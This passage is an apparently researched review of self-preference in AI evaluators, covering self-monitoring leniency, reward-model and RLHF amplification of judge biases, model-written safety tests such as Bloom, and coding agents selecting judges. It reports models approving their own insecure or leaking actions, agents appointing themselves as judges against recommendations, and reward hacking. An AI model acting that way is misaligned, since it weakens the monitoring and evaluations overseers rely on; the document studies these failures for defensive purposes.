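They tested ten models on programming, computer use and an office scenario in which an AI assistant could leak confidential documents. The models often judged an action more leniently when it appeared in their own turn. In one set of tests, where a hidden instruction had led a model to write insecure code, the model was five times more likely to approve the code when it appeared in its own turn. In the office scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and at 0 in its own turn. Large shifts towards severity were five to ten times less common than large shifts towards leniency.

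Khullar and colleagues could also measure accuracy for programming, because tests showed which code changes worked. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. When GPT-5 rated its own code, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, which presented the code afresh. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, both of which placed the code in GPT-5's own turn. The AUROC fell mostly because GPT-5 gave broken code higher ratings. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99.

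The leniency was strongest when a model rated an action it had actually produced. It often disappeared when the researchers put another model's action in its turn, so position alone usually isn't enough to cause it. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed collection of other models' actions could therefore miss the problem. In some of the computer-use scenarios, however, models were also more lenient towards actions they had not produced.

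Telling a model who wrote the text had little effect by comparison. When the action stayed in the user's message and only the stated author changed, a model's average risk ratings for insecure code typically varied by no more than 0.5 points out of ten. That range is wide enough to include the effects of stated authorship found in other studies, which were 0.20 points in the research-proposal experiment and 0.1 in Anthropic's. A model can therefore pass a test like Anthropic's and still be lenient when it reviews its own actions within one conversation.

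The cause of the leniency is unclear, but the experiments rule out differences in quality and style, which were the same in every format. The model was also able to recognise the mistake, because it caught the same one in a new conversation. Longer reasoning before the rating did not consistently reduce the leniency. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the model recognises its own answer "in some way". If it does, this is probably not the ability that authorship quizzes measure, because St. Amand and colleagues found that models identified their own text less well in an assistant turn than in a user's message. G. and Lindsey found that entropy drops when chat models read their own text, and in one model this drop first appeared only in the assistant's turn. The drop is a better candidate for the cause, but nobody has yet shown that it affects ratings.

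Replacing the action in the assistant's turn with a paraphrase that keeps the decision would be one way to test why the model is lenient. The leniency should shrink if it depends on the model's reaction to its own wording, but change little if it depends on staying consistent with an earlier decision.

### Why the label studies disagree

The studies differ most obviously in how large an effect they report for stated authorship, and much of that difference comes from how the evaluators were asked for a verdict. The table puts the effects on comparable scales.

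| Study | Labels | Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self- and Other-Labels*, story elements | Own or another model | Rating | 7% of the scale, towards "own" |
| *Self- and Other-Labels*, proposals | Own or another model | Rating | 2% of the scale, towards "own" |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Claude or a rival | Rating | 1% of the scale, towards Claude |
| Germani and Spitale | Person or LLM | Rating | Under 1% of the scale, usually towards "person" |
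| Saraf and colleagues | Three model names | Rating | Up to 12% of the scale |
| Saraf and colleagues | Three model names | Choice | Up to 50 points |
| Haverals and Martin, 14 models | Human or AI | Choice | 26 points, towards "human" |

Authorship labels moved ratings by a few per cent but choices by tens of percentage points, even when the same judges assessed the same blog posts in both ways. A small change in ratings can reverse many choices when passages are close in quality. Suppose AI passages and their competitors are equally good on average, and the gap a judge sees between them varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of one point. If the label "human" adds 0.35 points to a passage's rating, the AI passage wins 36% of the time when its competitor has that label and 64% when it has the label itself. This difference of about 27 percentage points is close to what Haverals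 and Martin found.

Differences in direction need other explanations. Reputation explains the blog post experiment well, but it can't explain the "your own selection" experiment, because no judge saw a name. The influence of reputation may also have faded, or it may depend on how prominent the name is. In Popov's experiment with late-2026 models, a judge's own family name hardly changed its marks on average.

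Modesty learned in training is harder to assess. Haverals and Martin suggest that it comes from training chat models to treat human preferences as the standard, and from training text that often criticises AI-written work. A preference for human labels is consistent with this explanation. So is an experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, cited in *Self- and Other-Labels*, in which judges favoured "expert" over "human", "human" over "LLM" and "LLM" over "unknown". The results for "own" labels do not conflict with it, because both labels in those experiments described a language model and a general penalty for machine work would have applied to both. A judge could prefer human work to machine work and still prefer its own work to that of other machines.

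These studies did not test whether training causes the preference for text labeled as human-written. A direct test would run the same label swap on a base model and on the chat version built from it. If the preference came from ordinary text, the base model should already have it, but if it came from training on human preferences, it should appear or grow in the chat version.

The effect of attribution also depends on the task. The same "own" label raised scores for novelty and lowered them for feasibility, and attributing text to a Chinese author lowered agreement on Taiwan but not on environmental topics. Popov's results similarly varied from one document to the next. An average near zero can therefore hide sizeable effects that cancel out across tasks.

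Labels can still sway newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had by far the largest preference for human labels among the 13 models that judged GPT-4's texts, but the other 12 were also all more sensitive to the labels than people were. Claude Opus 4.7 favoured Claude's name in Anthropic's test, although two earlier models had shown very little favouritism there. In a separate experiment, it raised its scores for story elements under the "own" label and did not lower them under the other label. Different research teams ran the two experiments, with different tasks and labels, so favouritism towards work it takes to be its own is probably a real trait of that model.

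## Effects on reward models

When developers train on a judge's verdicts, the judge's biases can persist after they stop using the judge. A reward model learns from the verdicts, and a policy then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. During this process, a small preference for one producer's text can grow, shrink or disappear, depending on how developers collect the comparisons and train the policy.

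### From verdicts to a reward

The usual formula linking reward scores to a labeller's choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as the average of

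−ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which falls as the chosen answers pull ahead of the rejected ones.

Suppose the judge likes a cue to the producer, such as an opening phrase that its own model often uses. Let c(y) be 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 if it does not. If q is quality and b is the bonus for the cue, the learned reward is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b·c(y)

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI-labelled rewards as the true reward plus a bias term, b. When two answers are equally good but only one has a cue to who produced it, their scores differ by b. If the judge picks the answer with the cue 55% of the time, b is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The reward model will also prefer an answer with the cue to a slightly better one without it, as long as a fair judge would pick the better one less than 55% of the time.

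The bonus also depends on how developers record the verdicts. A judge might give the answer with the cue a 55% probability in every such pair. If developers keep only the likelier verdict, that answer wins every time, and the reward model learns a bonus much larger than 0.20.

### From a reward to a policy

If training maximised the reward alone, the policy could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the old policy. For one prompt, the new policy π should maximise

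Σ π(y)·r(y) − τ·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀ is the old policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so this is called KL-regularised training.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier, η, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

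r(y) − τ·(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + η = 0

The logarithm therefore equals r(y)/τ plus a constant, and so

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, it has the same optimum, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes.

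According to this formula, a bonus of b multiplies the odds of an answer with the cue by e^(b/τ), which is about 7.4 when b = 0.20 and τ = 0.1. If half of the old policy's answers had the cue, about 88% of the new policy's will have it. If only 1% had it, the share will rise to about 7%.

The table shows the result of starting from 50% with each of three strengths of preference. The first and last strengths add the smallest and largest family advantages that Awuni and colleagues measured, 3.4 and 8.4 points, to an even split.

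| Judge's preference at equal quality | Bonus b | Share with the cue, τ = 1 | Share, τ = 0.1 | Share, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.4% | 0.14 | 53% | 80% | 94% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 58.4% | 0.34 | 58% | 97% | 99.9% |

When τ is 1, the policy uses the cue exactly as often as the judge prefers it. A smaller τ, which means a weaker penalty, amplifies the preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an answer with a preference above 70% makes up more than 99% of the outputs at τ = 0.1. A τ of 0.05 is realistic, since researchers used it to train policies for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models.

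These figures assume that the reward model has learned the judge's preferences exactly, that the cue is unrelated to quality, and that training reaches the optimum. They also assume that nobody rescales the rewards. Only the ratio r/τ matters, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling τ.

Training that stops early will usually shift the policy less than the formula predicts. But the result can also be more extreme than predicted. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. If the policy cannot represent the ideal spread of valid outputs, a very weak penalty can drive it towards just a few of them.

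### When the bias cancels

If both answers in every pair come from the policy being trained, a fixed bonus for that policy's text has no effect on the labels:

(q(A) + b) − (q(B) + b) = q(A) − q(B)

A reward model trained on these labels can't learn the bonus, because both answers in each comparison receive it equally. Even if the reward model had a bonus from another source, the new policy would be the same, because the bonus would multiply every answer's probability by the same factor, and dividing by the normalizing constant Z would cancel it. Saito and colleagues thought self-preference mattered little when AI labels replace human ones, because the comparisons are between answers by one model. *Icon²* (2025) describes drawing both answers from the same model, with the same settings, as common practice.

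But developers also train on pairs from different models. The Tulu preference mix, one of the datasets used in *RewardBench 2*, contains 270,000 comparisons that GPT-4o made between answers from a wide range of models. If GPT-4o favours a particular producer, the labels can reflect that preference. The reward model isn't given the producer's name, so it can learn the preference only through features of the text. When training moves on to the policy's own answers, some will have more of those features than others, so the bonus will no longer cancel out.

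Training on a mix of answers from different models can cause problems even without a biased judge. *More is Less* (2025) reports that safety training with DPO on answers from several models left the trained models vulnerable to attack. The paper's explanation is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit superficial differences between the chosen and rejected answers. Matching the answers for length or relevance did not solve the problem.

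An evaluator's preference for a feature such as length still affects its judgments when one model wrote both answers, if the answers differ in that feature. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers that one model, Vicuna 7B, had written to three creative-writing prompts. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when it was much longer. The longer answers may have been better, so the team also compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on a set of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. A policy trained on such labels could learn to write longer answers than people want.

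### A bonus for familiar wording

Familiarity also varies between answers by the same policy. Suppose the judge's bonus is b times the logarithm of the probability p(y) that it gives to the answer:

r(y) = q(y) + b·ln p(y)

Putting this into the formula for the new policy gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·p(y)^(b/τ)·exp(q(y)/τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the judge is the old policy, p and π₀ are the same, so

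π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + b/τ)·exp(q(y)/τ)

Among equally good answers, those that were already more likely become even more likely, so the policy's outputs become less varied. For example, suppose the old policy produces one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If b = τ, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69% to 31%. If b is four times τ, the split becomes 88% to 12%.

If the judge is a different model, the policy shifts towards the judge's wording instead. For example, if the judge gives the two jokes probabilities of 20% and 80%, and b = τ, the policy's split changes from 60–40 to 27–73. The policy can therefore pick up the judge's style without training on any of the judge's text. Its outputs may become more or less varied, depending on how the two models' probabilities combine.

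People's labels may have a similar effect. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) derive the same exponent for human raters who prefer typical text, and argue that this preference helps explain why trained models give such similar answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, they found that the more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated b was 0.57 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using those from the GLM 4.5 base model.

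These estimates do not show how much a policy would narrow. The fit in *Verbalized Sampling* uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. With b = 0.57 and τ = 0.1, the derivation gives an exponent of 6.7. If the bonus instead depends on the per-token average, the exponent for a 100-token answer is about 1.06. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the preference for predictable text may be justified.

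For AI judges, b may often be small. Only one of the seven judges in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment with stories clearly preferred more predictable text.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model is usually trained from a language model and can keep some of that model's preferences. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models ranked answers by eight models to 977 prompts. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so the answers' quality could not explain differences between the rankings. Reward models from each of the three families ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than the other reward models did.

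The reward models still preferred their base model's answers when the researchers separated them by training data. A developer can therefore give a reward model a preference for one model family through the choice of base model, even if the labels are fair. The training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu comparisons, some of which involved answers by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did.

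Reward models can also inherit values from the models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons, yet the top answers were versions of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one. On 27 prompts that asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed on 27 prompts that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever.

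Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference between the two was largest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome the difference. The same amount did not close the gap between Qwen and either Llama or Gemma.

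The pretrained models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. A reward model may therefore prefer what its base model was likely to write, which is a form of the familiarity bonus. But the main evidence comes from one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these reward models.

Other studies trace reward models' preferences to the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to Gemma's preferences, with the reward calculated as a weighted sum of scores for named behaviours. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the written principles guiding Gemma's labels discouraged it. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the same answers for 40 personality traits. The labels showed some bias towards each annotator's own model family, but switching the annotator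 from Gemini to Claude changed the average trait scores of Gemini and Claude models, relative to those of GPT models, by only about 0.02.

Reward models can also rely on style more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features that bias preference models had an average correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. This pattern doesn't hold for every feature or model. Length, for instance, barely affected the trained judge that Hou and colleagues tested.

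### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy on it. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

selected answer = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

When a reward model is used to pick the best of n answers, a bonus for a cue directly affects the choice. If half of all answers have the cue and all are equally good, the selected answer has the cue unless none of the n does, which happens about once in 65,000 prompts when n is 16. Differences in quality weaken the effect. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 reward points, a bonus of 0.20 puts the cue in about 56% of the selected answers when n is 2, and in about 67% when n is 16.

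A fixed bonus for the model's own text cancels here too, because all n answers receive it. But it does not cancel if the candidates come from several models, for instance when a developer collects the best answer from each set for training data.

A reward model that selects answers well won't necessarily work well for training. In one experiment for *RewardBench 2*, reward models scored and selected from 16 answers that Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of a Tulu model, gave to each question. In another, researchers trained the same model on reward models' scores using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method. When selecting answers, three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct achieved average scores of 54.7 to 56.4, compared with 48.0 to 53.8 for nine Tulu-based ones. But in PPO, the Llama-based reward models raised the trained model's average from 54.1 to at most 56.4, while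 the Tulu-based ones raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7.

The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's base. The scores measure task performance, so they don't show that either group favoured its own text. But they suggest that using a reward model from a different lineage to avoid favouritism could make training less effective, even when the lineages are as closely related as Tulu 3 8B and Llama 8B Instruct, which descend from the same Llama base model.

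### Experiments with training

Much of the concern about self-preference in reward models rests on studies that examined only judging. Chen, Wei and colleagues name reward modelling as a use of AI evaluators, but their experiments measured only the evaluators' verdicts. Awuni and colleagues state that they studied a fixed evaluation panel, not a training pipeline. The prediction that a 55% preference for a producer's cue will put that cue in 88% of a policy's answers is a calculation that no published experiment seems to have tested.

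Li, Sun and colleagues' study of preference leakage includes the closest test with ordinary questions. When Mistral student models learned through DPO from GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of answers, the leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. So training on a judge's choices alone can make that judge favor a policy more. But the experiment covered only one pair of judges, and some of the effect may reflect reasonable differences in the judges' standards.

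Other experiments isolate preferences unrelated to quality. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had Qwen 2.5 7B write sequences of numbers. They told a second copy of the model that it loved a particular animal and measured how this changed the probability it gave to each sequence. In each group of five, they labelled the sequence whose probability rose most as preferred and the one whose probability rose least as rejected. Training the first copy on these pairs with DPO increased its preference for the animal, while reversing the labels reduced it. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

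*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the familiarity bonus more directly by making the judge's log-probability the whole reward. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge built from the same model, but with a preference for one animal, scored the lists. The study compared pairs of trained models whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 48 settings, the trained models' own preferences clearly shifted towards their judges' animals. Removing only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges eliminated the effect.

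The policy wrote all the answers in these comparisons, so the experiment confirms that comparing answers from the same policy doesn't cancel a preference that varies from one answer to another. However, the shifts were small, and in several settings the policy's choice of animal hardly changed when it answered a question. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer from judges of the other model family. Those judges changed the policies, but their preference for the animal led them to favour different lists, which did not move the policies towards it. In further tests, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed those tendencies on to the policies' answers.

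Labels from a biased judge can still improve a policy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), people compared a policy's outputs from before and after training on AI labels. They preferred the outputs from after training 68% of the time when the labels came from a model the same size as the policy, and 71% of the time when they came from a larger model.

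## Effects on tests written and graded by models

Developers must still test a model after training it, and other models now write and grade many of the tests. The method goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write 154 sets of questions about traits such as sycophancy and the desire to avoid being shut down. Most of those questions had fixed answer options, so no judge had to read the replies. Newer tests put a model in an open-ended situation, and another model reads the transcript and decides what happened.

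A test of this kind has a writer that drafts the scenarios or questions, a target that responds, and a grader. If q(m) is the score that target m deserves, its measured score with writer w and grader g is roughly

s(m) = q(m) + h(w) + l(g) + f(m, w) + k(m, g)

Here h(w) is how easy the writer's items are for every target, and l(g) is how lenient the grader is with everyone. The last two terms depend on the pairing, where f is the extra advantage that target m gets from this writer's items and k is the extra leniency it gets from this grader. The writer and grader may also share a blind spot, so that no item tests for a certain fault and the grader misses it when it appears.

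### Bloom

Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool that automates all of these steps, in December 2025. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads a researcher's description of a behaviour, with any example transcripts, and works out what to measure.
2. **Ideation.** It writes detailed scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out.
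3. **Rollout.** It plays the user and invents the results of any tools, while the target responds.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each model on each behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role except the target. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

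One of the behaviours was self-preferential bias, defined as knowingly choosing an option that favours oneself when one should be neutral. For example, the target model might have to choose the best of several equally good abstracts, one of them supposedly its own. According to Anthropic's announcement, the rate of this bias was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, 53% to 61% for most GPT models, and at least 70% for DeepSeek V3.

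Claude models had the lowest rates overall across the four behaviours, but the evaluator was a Claude model and may have been lenient with them. It also knew which model it was testing in the self-preference suite. However, Opus 4.1 gave itself a rate of 85% for self-preservation, one of the highest in that suite, so it was not lenient with Claude on every behaviour. Some gaps are also far larger than family preference usually produces, such as 0% for Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on encouraging delusions. Family preference could more easily explain a ten-point gap on self-preference.

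More reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 favour itself less often, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. The drop came from the model more often noticing the conflict of interest and declining to judge its own entry, not from spreading its choices more evenly among the options. Declining is good behaviour in a conversation, but a judge in an automated pipeline usually has to return a verdict, and this result doesn't show that its verdicts would be fairer.

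The *evaluator's* reasoning effort also affected the rankings. Gupta and colleagues compared rankings of four Claude models using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but only 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, so it was mostly the other three models that changed places.

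### Checking Bloom against people

To validate the judge, the team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared these scores with those of 11 models. Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Sonnet 4.5 (0.75). The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying where Claude models went wrong. Rank correlation also can't detect uniform leniency, since taking two points off every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But the team also checked agreement by score band and found it strongest for the lowest and highest scores, which matter most for a threshold.

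They also tested whether Bloom could find faults they had added on purpose. They instructed Claude models to show ten quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Since both models in each comparison were Claude, any general leniency towards Claude would have cancelled out.

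The other roles affect the results too. When different models wrote questions about politics, Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's, while GPT-5's were largely neutral. When different models played the user, the gap between the increasingly cheerful model and the ordinary one was only one point with GPT-5, compared with about six points with the others. Opus 4.1 was the best at drawing out the quirks. It may be especially good at finding weaknesses in related models, or it may just be good at this task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all the targets were Claude models.

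A target may also behave better because it detects that a model wrote the scenario. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had six models write transcripts of ordinary use and then judge one another's transcripts, estimating the probability that each was a test. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in these estimates. Every model gave Claude's transcripts lower estimates, while GPT's and Gemini's received higher ones. Estimates differed little by model family, averaging 0.498 for transcripts from the judge's own family and 0.521 for the rest. The choice of writer can therefore change how a target behaves without favouring models from the writer's own family.

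### Benchmarks that favour their writer

The clearest evidence that a test can favour the model that wrote it comes from translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data (Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo). All three models translated all the texts into English. The researchers then compared each model's rank on its own texts with its rank on the other two models' texts.

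| Model | Wrote the texts, independent program graded | Wrote the texts and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 places higher | 0.26 places higher |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 places higher | 0.29 places higher |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 places higher | 0.55 places higher |

With only three models in the ranking, these shifts were enough to put each model first on its own benchmark. The independent program was a translation metric unrelated to any of the three, so the middle column shows only the effect of writing the test. Most of Claude's advantage came from the grading.

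Part of the writer's advantage came from bad texts. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and Gemini translated them better than its competitors did. A writer that also supplied a reference translation tended to avoid sentences it couldn't translate well. When Xu and colleagues kept only the most varied quarter of each model's texts, the writer's advantage shrank for all three models.

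They conclude that the bias nearly disappears in languages that the models know well. Their test with chatbot prompts supports this for Gemini and Claude, whose advantages in English were within 0.02 places of zero. But GPT-4.1 had an advantage of about 0.21 places in both English and Korean and 0.22 in Bemba, so fluency does not explain its bias.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions with correct answers. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of seven models, and compared this ratio on a benchmark the model wrote with the ratio on a human-written one. The ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark, by 0.103 for maths and 0.058 for language understanding. A model of average ability would therefore score about 10% above average on its own maths test.

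The main cause of the advantage was errors in the answer key. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and gets 10 of the answers wrong. If it repeats those 10 mistakes when it takes the test, it scores 100%, while a rival that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by keeping human-written questions and letting the model write only the key, which gave it an advantage of 0.092 in maths and 0.055 in language. They measured the effects of topic choice and wording separately. Errors in the key accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in maths and 80% in language, while wording accounted for 15% and 9%.

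This helps explain why several other studies found no favouritism. *DevBench* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write 684 programming tasks, and models did not do significantly better on tasks from their own family. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), where models write puzzles that ask which sentence doesn't belong in a text, none of four model families came first on its own benchmark. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) uses a Kimi model only to write the notes and takes its answers from structured patient data, so Kimi has less room to favour itself because it doesn't decide what counts as correct. When another model rewrote the notes, every model tested became worse at finding information in them, by 0.058 to 0.144, but Kimi lost no special advantage.

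A model's general strength can also be mistaken for an advantage from having written the test. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the families that helped build the benchmark scored 5.88 points higher overall than the others, but their lead was no larger on the model-written questions.

The way test prompts are selected can also put a model at a disadvantage. Anthropic built one of its tests for invented tool results by keeping prompts that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, and it warns that this makes Opus 4.6 look worse on the test than other models.

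### Right ranking, wrong score

A biased test can rank models in the right order and still make them look safer or less safe than they are. In the invented example below, a developer releases a model only if it fails fewer than 5% of safety scenarios.

| Model | True failure rate | Grader misses half of all failures | Grader misses 15% of B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
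| B | 4.4% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| C | 8.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |

The grader that is lenient to everyone ranks the models correctly but passes C, which should fail. The grader that favours B gets all three release decisions right but wrongly ranks B above A. In the formula at the start of this section, the first error comes from l(g), which is the same for all targets, and the second from k(m, g). The writer's terms, h and f, work the same way. The first kind of error doesn't change the order of a leaderboard, but it can change which models pass a safety threshold.

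Real tests show both patterns. *UniCode* (2025) compared programming problems written by two models and found that absolute scores changed, but the scores of six target models remained almost perfectly correlated (0.984). *SHELF* (2026) cites work by Gill and colleagues in which model-written versions of two reading tests were valid but easier for models than the human-written originals. A judge's bias towards its own model family may also be too small to change the ranking. In *CSWBench* (2026), a test of stories that mix languages, a GPT judge overrated its own family by about half a point in one of two formats, yet the ranking of twelve models stayed the same. In the translation benchmarks, where the three models were close in quality, a smaller bias changed which model ranked first.

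The most worrying absolute errors come from *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), a study of mental health chatbots. GPT, Claude and Gemini judges scored 3,000 messages from 0 to 5, a third of them from each judge's own company. The Gemini judge marked 9.7% of the crisis responses as failures, while the Claude judge marked 30.8%. On the 173 messages that a psychologist also scored, Gemini rated crisis handling 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did. Because there was only one psychologist, this comparison is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

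Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini scored its own company's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, while GPT and Claude scored theirs 0.12 points lower. They conclude that only Gemini favours itself, but these figures mix favouritism with general leniency. The published averages imply that Gemini was also about 0.56 points more generous than the other judges on other companies' messages, so the gap between its treatment of its own messages and others' was about 0.43 points. Claude was about 0.89 points stricter than the other judges on other companies' messages but only 0.12 points stricter on its own, a gap of about 0.77 points. Some of Claude's gap may come from the 5-point maximum, which leaves judges less room to disagree about good answers.

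Other safety tests found little favouritism. *AURA-Eval* (2026) uses GPT, Claude and Gemini judges to decide whether agents acted safely. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the judge from the tested model's own company, the model's measured rate of safe behaviour changed by at most 2.0 points, which was not significant. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), judges were no more lenient about sycophancy in models from their own families, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly stricter with its own outputs.

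### Agents that choose the judge

Developers increasingly have coding agents build pipelines in which models write and grade tests, so a model may also decide which model grades. *The Quiet Bundling* tested two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, in three roles.

Claude and Codex showed no meaningful favouritism as code reviewers. Each graded 25 pieces of Python code that the researchers had randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Claude gave similar grades to code attributed to either AI, and both agents graded code attributed to a human slightly higher.

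When programming, Claude and Codex strongly favoured their own companies' software. The agents had to add an AI feature to programs that didn't yet use any company's models. Given a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's software package more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's nearly always. When the prompt used invented figures to present the competitor's package as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time.

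The third role was designing an evaluation. In 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or judging the results of a clinical trial, the agents had to appoint models as judges. Both almost always appointed their own model when they were given no list of candidates. Codex often followed the prompt's recommendation of another model, but Claude appointed itself 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor.

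Claude's resistance to choosing competitors came mostly from Claude Code, the program around the model. When the researchers called the same Opus 4.6 directly, it appointed itself 7% of the time in that condition and chose Anthropic's package over the recommended competitor's 16% of the time. Claude Code gives the model a list of skills, including one for working with Anthropic's package, and the model cited that skill when explaining its choice of software. It gave no such explanation for appointing itself, so the cause of that choice is less certain.

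An agent might pick its own company's products because they are popular or familiar, and *The Quiet Bundling* had no unaffiliated agents for comparison. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models whose companies have ties to a cloud or AI platform with three whose companies have none, on 20 programming scenarios. Six of the ten chose services from their affiliated platforms significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents on whole projects, the largest difference was 39.2 points.

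Results on delegation are more mixed. In *DecisionBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed tasks to other models from its own company 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though this figure is based on only 52 delegations. Claude models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own company's models less often than chance would predict.

The null result for code review shows that a test for one kind of favouritism can miss another. An agent that marks labelled code fairly may still write its own model into the pipeline as the judge, bringing in all of that judge's biases.

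### When Claude grades Claude

Many developers deliberately choose a judge from the target's own family. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5.5 both questioned and graded versions of GPT-4.1. Because the study compares versions of one model, any bonus the judge gave to the GPT family would largely cancel out in the comparison. Such a bonus is a more serious problem when a study is meant to measure how safe a model is in absolute terms.

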